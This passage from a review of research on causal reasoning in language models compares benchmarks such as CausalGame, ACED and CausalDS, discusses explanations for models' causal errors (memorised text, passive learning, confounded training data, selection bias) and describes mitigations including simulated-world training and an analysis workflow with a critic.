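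Each model could test 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, which the researchers then tested on 1,000 drones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68% survival, while the best possible designs would reach 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Submitting the starting design unchanged gave 49%, and random designs gave 52%. The models were already a few months old when the results came out and did not include GPT-6 Astra, so current models may do better.

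CausalGame measured the effect of selection by giving the models a balanced sample instead. Average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5% for models that worked in several steps, and from 65.4% to 72.6% for models that answered in one step. Selection therefore lowered survival by 7 to 9 percentage points, but the models fell short of the best designs even without it.

The rest of the gap may be partly due to chance. If a model tests drones in batches of 20 and 70% survive on average, the survival rate in each batch has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is about as large as the whole gap between the best model and the lower end of the optimum, and the model has seven parts to adjust. In 10% of the sessions with the antenna problem, a model tried a suitably weak antenna but submitted a strong one. In one of these, Opus 4.5 had seen 70% survival with the weak antenna before it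 changed the design. This looks like a failure of causal understanding, but an unlucky batch could also lead a sensible designer to make the same change.

The written reports are stronger evidence. Each model had to explain its final design, and three other language models judged the explanations. The judges credited only 5% to 7% of sessions with causal reasoning. Even for the designs with the highest survival rates, most reports did not fully explain why the design worked. The judges agreed only moderately on the causal points, which the researchers attribute to the large number of zero scores.

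### Why the benchmarks disagree

One benchmark can suggest that the best models have almost mastered causal reasoning, and another that they have barely started. The main reason seems to be how much of the causal question the researchers have already asked:

| Benchmark | What the task states | What the model has to find | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalDS, realistic exam | the story behind the data and the question to answer | whether an estimate is justified, and the estimate | 96% of yes-or-no and similar questions |
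| ACED, causal questions | the causal question or the decision to make | which data to collect and what they show | 94% correct |
| ACED, repairs | that performance has fallen | what to test, and which changes to make | 53% repaired |
| CausalGame | that more drones should survive | how the unseen drones were lost | 68% survival, with 78–85% possible |

The second row is a separate part of ACED. Its questions specify what the model should compare, such as by asking for a treatment that improves one outcome without harming another. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90% of these questions right with its best set-up, but repaired only 2% of the broken systems in its single run. GPT-6 Astra never scored above 77% on the questions, yet it was the best at repairs. The two parts also differ in variables, time limits and memory rules, so this is not a controlled comparison.

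The other benchmarks support the same conclusion, though. In CausalDS, some models did check whether an effect could be estimated, but mainly when the question raised the issue. In CausalPitfalls, scores fell as the questions gave fewer hints. A high score on questions that name the causal problem is therefore weak evidence that a model will detect the problem in an ordinary request for data analysis.

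None of the newer benchmarks directly tests the simplest form of the collider error. Testing for it would mean giving a model a fixed dataset, with no description of the causal graph and no chance to experiment, and checking whether it adjusts for a collider unprompted. CausalPitfalls comes closest with its Berkson datasets, but its published scores combine results on these with results on Simpson's paradox, and the models it tested are old.

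### Failures of search, dose and memory

A model can understand confounding perfectly well and still fail to repair a system, for instance because it never finds the right dose. The ACED researchers recorded how far each investigation got:

| Share of systems in which the model … | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tested a control that mattered on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 55% |
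| also tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| tried out a repair that worked | 50% | 44% | 39% | 20% |
| recommended a repair that worked | 50% | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| also explained the cause correctly | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% |

The two OpenAI models nearly always found a control that mattered and moved it the right way. When they failed, it was usually because they missed the right dose or a second control, which means they searched incompletely rather than mistook correlation for causation. Opus 5.5 more often failed at an earlier step. In some systems it tested a control only in the harmful direction, as we would expect if it had trusted a misleading correlation. The records don't show why it did this, so poor planning is also a possible explanation.

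Limited memory also explains some of the failures. At each step, the models saw only the latest result and their own notes, although they could run code on the stored data, while the simple program kept everything. When the models could see the whole history, GPT-6 Astra's repair rate rose from 50% to 65%, above the program's 51%. Opus 5.5 improved from 39% to 52%, and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed. Each of these results comes from a single run, and chance variation is considerable. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair rate ranged from 35% to 50% in three runs under the same conditions.

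In just over half of the failures in CausalDS, the model was right to attempt an estimate, but its figure was too far off or its interval was poor. Another 43% were reasoning errors, such as claiming that an effect could be estimated when it couldn't, and the rest were technical faults. The main problem in the numerical failures was overconfidence. Intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so only 39% of the time, and about 72% of those that missed it were centred close to the true value but too narrow. Leban and colleagues had deliberately made many of the measurements noisy, and with clean measurements the intervals contained the true value 79% of the time. These models mostly underestimated the noise in the data, a statistical error that can occur without any confounder or collider.

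A model may find a good solution without correctly explaining why it works. In ACED, only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct account of the cause. This matters less if the system stays the same, but an explanation should help the model judge whether a result will hold up. CausalGame provides some evidence for this. In sessions where 75% to 85% of the test drones survived, the final designs did 3 points better than the tests if the model had explained the mechanism, and 4.5 points worse if it had not. But this comparison is observational, and a more capable model might both write a better explanation and choose a more reliable design.

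## Why do language models make these errors, and what reduces them?

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in text that people have written. According to the main explanations, its causal errors come either from what that text contains or from the limits of what anyone can learn just by reading. Each of these explains some of the errors, but none shows that language models can't reason about causes.

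### Repeating what people have written

A person can learn that temperature falls with altitude by measuring it in many places or by reading an encyclopedia. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argued that language models only ever do the equivalent of reading the encyclopedia. One of its examples is the strong correlation (0.79) between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has, for which national wealth is a likely common cause. A model that has read this explanation can correctly answer, without analysing any data, that eating more chocolate would not produce more laureates.

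Zečević and colleagues conjectured that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the answer was in the training text and repeating it reduced the model's training error. Proving this would require finding the relevant facts in the training text and showing that they were the best answers for the model to learn. The researchers considered both steps close to impossible, so they tested only how often models answered correctly.

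GPT-3 got 9 of 20 questions right on chains such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-4 got all 20 right, but an earlier version of the study was already online and might have been in its training data. GPT-4 also got all six questions right about causal chains between invented things such as "quab" and "blaong". It could not have read that quabs cause blaongs, so this result is hard to reconcile with the conjecture.

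There is better evidence that memory matters. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo and BLOOM, two models whose training text anyone can search. In OLMo's text, "smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Both models tended to be more accurate about relations that appeared more often.

That correlation could be confounded, since common relations may also be easier to guess. So Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between made-up words, inserted them into documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on those documents. Its accuracy rose with each increase in repetitions. Adding statements that denied the relation, while keeping 1,000 correct ones, lowered the model's confidence in it.

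But models' answers also depend on the situation described. Feng and colleagues also described situations that made a relation more or less likely to hold. Rain causes flooding in a monsoon where the drains are poor, for example, but not in a light shower where they are good. On one set of well-known relations, GPT-4o answered "yes" 87% of the time when no situation was described, 96% when the situation made the relation more likely and 35% when it made the relation less likely.

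Models may well memorise general rules, such as "causes of causes are causes", and apply them to new words. But reasoning from a causal graph involves applying general rules to unfamiliar cases, for people as well. A defender of the conjecture who made this reply would therefore be giving up the claim that models only repeat facts. The conjecture is more useful for explaining particular errors, such as judging the drinks HealthPlus and UltraSugar by their names.

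### Learning about causes without experimenting

Another argument, made by Pearl, is that a system trained only to fit observed data can learn associations but not causes, whatever it is trained to optimise. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) replied in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that text isn't purely observational, because it contains reports of experiments, and the results remain experimental when someone else reads them. A model can also learn from such reports how to run an experiment, then run one itself after training.

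They tested this with a small neural network and simulated systems of five variables, A to E. In each system, the network could first set each variable once and see what happened. It then had to make a particular variable as high as possible. It learned entirely by imitating records of an expert doing this, and never acted for itself during training.

In the training systems, D never affected E, even indirectly, although a confounder could make the two correlated. In the test systems, E depended mainly on D or on a path that ran through D. The network still came close to the best possible result. Its choices were much closer to the expert's than to those of simple rules based on correlations, so it had learned to use the results of its own experiments. In another test, with ten variables, it also experimented correctly on combinations of variables it had never seen tested.

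Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It played games in which it had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of these properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could solve games in which the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

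Explanations can even help a network choose between possible causes that always occur together in its training data. In another experiment, every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when no single object was unique in all three properties. Explanations mentioning colour or texture likewise led networks to choose by those properties.

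These results show that a network can learn a causal strategy from passive data, but not that ordinary text teaches such strategies well. The simulated systems were small, the expert was nearly perfect, and the network needed to experiment at test time. Confounding in the data remained a problem if the network could only observe.

### When observations drown out experiments

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tested whether adding more experimental data to the training data would fix causal errors, using small models trained from scratch on simulated worlds with 5 to 12 variables. In the test worlds, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated even though raising X raised Y.

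Each question came with four records from the world and asked what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. By asking this for several values of X, Xun could see whether the model thought X raised or lowered Y. The first experiment gave the models only observational records with each question and varied the share of training examples that came from interventions:

| Share of interventional examples in training | Correct direction |
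|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% |

More interventional training made the models predict larger effects, but in the wrong direction. Xun concludes that the models learned the size of effects from interventions and copied the direction from the correlation in the records. The 50% in the first row reflects guessing. Related tests at this stage used only ten worlds each, so small differences between the rows probably mean little.

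Four observational records can't show the direction of an effect when there is a hidden confounder, so a model could only guess from what was typical in training. Most training questions were about pairs of variables without this confounding, for which the correlation had the same direction as the effect, so it was sensible to guess that the same was true here.

Xun's next experiment is harder to excuse, because some of the records came from interventions on X and did show the direction. All three models below had 100% interventional questions in training, and Xun tested each on the same 50 worlds:

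| Records given with each question | Correct direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| observational and interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four errors in the last row could be due to noise. Even a perfect reader of a few noisy records would get the direction wrong in about 9% of worlds. Xun averaged over eight sets of records to lower this rate from 26%.

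The models in the table also saw different kinds of records during training, so the model in the middle row might never have learned to use interventional records. To check, Xun deleted the observational records from the questions, and the model then got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. When Xun kept the observational records and doubled the interventional ones, it was right in only 4 of 8. In a larger test on 37 worlds, the model was right in 31 with one observational record, 22 with two and 17 with four. It could use the results of interventions, but followed the correlation when both were present.

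This fits the findings of Lampinen and colleagues, whose network collected its own experimental evidence and had no misleading records alongside it. It might also help explain why some models in ACED struggled when confounding had reversed a correlation, though nobody has tested that. Xun's main models had only about 26 million parameters and processed numbers, not language. At 930 million parameters, the model with mixed records still got the direction wrong in 14 of 44 worlds, compared with 3 of 50 for the model with interventional records only. But the larger models predicted almost no effect in many worlds, so they may have been poorly trained. These experiments can't show whether a leading model that reasons before answering would make the same mistake.

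### Expecting an effect

Xun's models also tended to predict positive effects on graphs from CLadder, even where the true effect was negative. The effects in their training worlds had been positive. Making effects randomly positive or negative in training helped the interventional-only model in the simulated worlds, but the tendency to predict positive effects on CLadder hardly changed.

Commercial models may also lean towards inferring effects. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients. In every list, patients were equally likely to recover with or without a treatment. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 ("not effective") to 100 ("totally effective").

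| | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues think this supports the view that models reproduce causal language without understanding it. But the ratings were no lower for invented treatments and diseases than for real drugs such as paracetamol, so the models can't have been recalling which treatments work. A general expectation that treatments work would fit the ratings better, and the models could have learned it from text, since people probably write more about treatments that work than about ones that don't.

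A rating above 0 can also be defensible. Suppose that 4 of 10 treated patients and 4 of 10 untreated patients recover. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −43 to +43 percentage points, so someone who expects most drugs in trials to work a little could reasonably rate this one above 0. With 50 patients in each group and the same recovery rates, the interval shrinks to about 19 points either way. An average rating of 76 is hard to defend at either sample size.

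The test has other weaknesses. Errors could only push ratings up, as in the human experiment with the useless drug, and models may avoid extreme numbers. The lists included no effective treatments, so we don't know whether the models would have rated those higher. The models are also old, and Carro and colleagues didn't ask them to reason step by step.

### Who gets written about

Text is a selected sample of the world, and selection can create correlations in it. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, gives Wikipedia biographies as an example:

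Date of birth → Access to resources ← Gender.

Access to resources, the collider here, helps people become well known enough for a biography, so looking only at people with biographies conditions on an effect of the collider. Suppose that half of all people are women in every period and that 2 in 1,000 men get a biography. If 0.2 in 1,000 women born in 1850 get one, and 0.8 in 1,000 born in 1950, women make up 9% of the earlier biographies and 29% of the later ones. Gender and date are then correlated in the biographies but not in the population. If women's chances had been a tenth of men's in both periods, their share would have been 9% each time, with no correlation. This follows from the product rule for selection described earlier.

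McMilin asked two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to fill in the missing word in sentences such as "___ was a teenager, in 1953." Both gave higher probabilities to female words as the year moved from 1801 to 2011, with correlations above 0.75. Selection could explain this, but so could other features of old text, such as the use of "he" for people in general.

A comparison using the names of Reddit forums is a more direct test. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and BERT's did not. RoBERTa associated female words with the forums where more women comment, and BERT's association was only a fifth to a tenth as strong. This difference is what we would expect from selection through Reddit. But RoBERTa also had other extra training data, and some forum topics interest one gender more than the other, so McMilin calls for more testing. *Selection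 Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) continues this work and looks at ways to overcome the bias.

Better reasoning would not necessarily correct these errors, because a model may describe its training text accurately and still be wrong about the world. Similarly, a doctor's conclusions may be true of hospital patients but not of the town's whole population.

### Training on simulated worlds

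Researchers can't easily collect enough real causal questions with known answers to train a model, but they can simulate worlds where the answers are known. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had a language model write such worlds as computer programs, adding one variable at a time. They found out what an intervention would do by changing the program and running it.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on worlds whose variables had meaningless four-letter names. The model tried to answer questions about interventions and about what would have happened in other circumstances. Astorga and colleagues kept its correct solutions, trained it on those, and moved on to larger worlds. These are the shares of questions that it and some other models answered correctly:

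| | Meaningless variables | Medical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before this training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after this training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without it | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, without it | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, without it | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The scores are low partly because the model had to predict every variable in the world. The 13-point gain on medical worlds is the more important result, because the model never saw any in training. In CLadder, by contrast, models could improve by learning the quirks of one question generator. Training also helped when ordinary language replaced the program code. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much from training on worlds it wrote itself as from training on worlds GPT-5 wrote.

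Still, Qwen3-4B did better on the medical worlds without the special training, so using a newer model could help more than the training. The questions also describe the whole causal system, so a model only has to work out the consequences of a known graph, which leading models already do fairly well. It doesn't have to notice a confounder or collider that nobody mentioned.

### Making the model check its analysis

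Another approach is to leave the model as it is and control how it analyses data. Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, describe a system used at Netflix. It works as follows:

1. A person writes a plan that names the treatment, the outcome and the possible confounders.
2. The model runs a prepared analysis, using standard statistical software.
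3. The analysis checks whether treated and untreated people are similar on the confounders after weighting, and whether there are enough comparable people in both groups.
4. A second role for the model, the critic, reviews the results and reports any problems.
5. The person inspects the analysis and decides whether to trust it.

The analysis gives each person a score, and the average score is the estimated effect:

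μ₁ − μ₀ + T(Y − μ₁)/e − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − e).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the outcomes predicted for someone like this person with and without treatment, and Y is the actual outcome. T is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, and e is the propensity score. The last two terms correct the predictions using their errors. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the propensity scores are right, as long as the plan includes all the confounders. But if e is 0.01, a treated person's error is multiplied by 100. The system therefore leaves out people whose propensity scores are very close to 0 or 1, and the critic has to report that the result applies only to the rest.

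Netflix used the system to estimate whether a new type of entertainment kept people subscribing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only the plan, ran an ordinary regression. With the full system, the same model produced an estimate a quarter as large. Most subscribers had almost no chance of trying the new entertainment, so the regression had relied on comparing unlike people. The smaller estimate is probably more trustworthy, but nobody knows the true effect. The smaller estimate also applies to a narrower group of subscribers, which could explain some of the difference.

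In a fairer test on ten simulated datasets, Sonnet 4.6's estimates were unrelated to the true effects when it had only a plan, a small sample of the data and a path to the rest. With the full system, it recovered the true effect in nine of the ten. It was also more accurate with the full system than when it could write and run its own code, even with instructions to use double machine learning.

Chou and colleagues also used real data on job training, where an experiment had found that training raised earnings by an average of 1,794 dollars. They replaced the experiment's control group with people from one of two national surveys, and the raw comparisons then showed apparent losses of 15,205 and 8,498 dollars. Over 20 resampled versions of the data, the system's typical error was 52% of the true effect with the first survey and 19% with the second. With the first survey, the critic did not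 approve the estimate in 19 of the 20 versions because too few people were comparable. Models in CausalDS often lacked this safeguard and gave estimates that their data couldn't support.

The 1,794-dollar figure is famous, so a model might have memorised it. To rule this out, Chou and colleagues renamed the variables and changed the true effect by altering the trainees' earnings. When the model had the full data in its prompt, its estimates rose by about 80 cents for every dollar added to the true effect, whereas a memorised answer would have stayed the same.

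These checks don't show whether the plan includes the right variables. If someone includes a collider, the system will make the groups similar on it, and the balance check will pass. The system also can't detect a hidden confounder. It is most useful for preventing careless comparisons, and the person who wrote the plan is still responsible for the causal assumptions.

### Do models inherit human errors?

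Most of the models that Dettki and colleagues tested on the psychologists' task did not copy human mistakes, even though the human writing they learn from contains them.

If people make these errors because they reason from a sample of imagined states, language models may make fewer of them. Writing usually records a person's conclusion and not the states they imagined in reaching it, so a model has little chance to learn the shortcut. Its training text can also include textbooks that state the correct rule.

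Some of language models' errors resemble people's. In one type of experiment, a machine lights up when certain objects are placed on it, and participants have to find out which. Adults do well when any one of the objects is enough, but struggle when the machine needs two together. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), earlier research found the same weakness in language models, while young children explored with less bias. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), adults chose their own tests and got much better at rules that needed two objects, though these rules still took them more tests. Some leading models were nearly as accurate as people, but they often explored less efficiently and had a similar gap between the two kinds of rule.

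Models may share this weakness with people for reasons other than having learned it from them. Rules that need two causes are harder for any learner to find, because testing one object at a time reveals nothing. Text may also describe single causes more often than joint ones.

Models may also share people's illusions of causality, but we can't compare the size of the error because Carro and colleagues did not give people the same lists. They had expected models to do well, partly because people usually form these illusions through experience, not from language. The models' high ratings are therefore evidence against the idea that models pick up only the biases people express in writing.

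A few causes of human error apply more clearly to models. People and models both rely on familiar stories when judging data, and both do worse when they can't keep all the results in view. Other causes, such as the fear of regret in the Monty Hall problem, don't apply to models. Even similar failures may need different remedies. Enke's participants overlooked numbers that weren't on the screen, and a reminder about them helped. Xun's model was given the experimental results but did better only when the misleading observations were removed.
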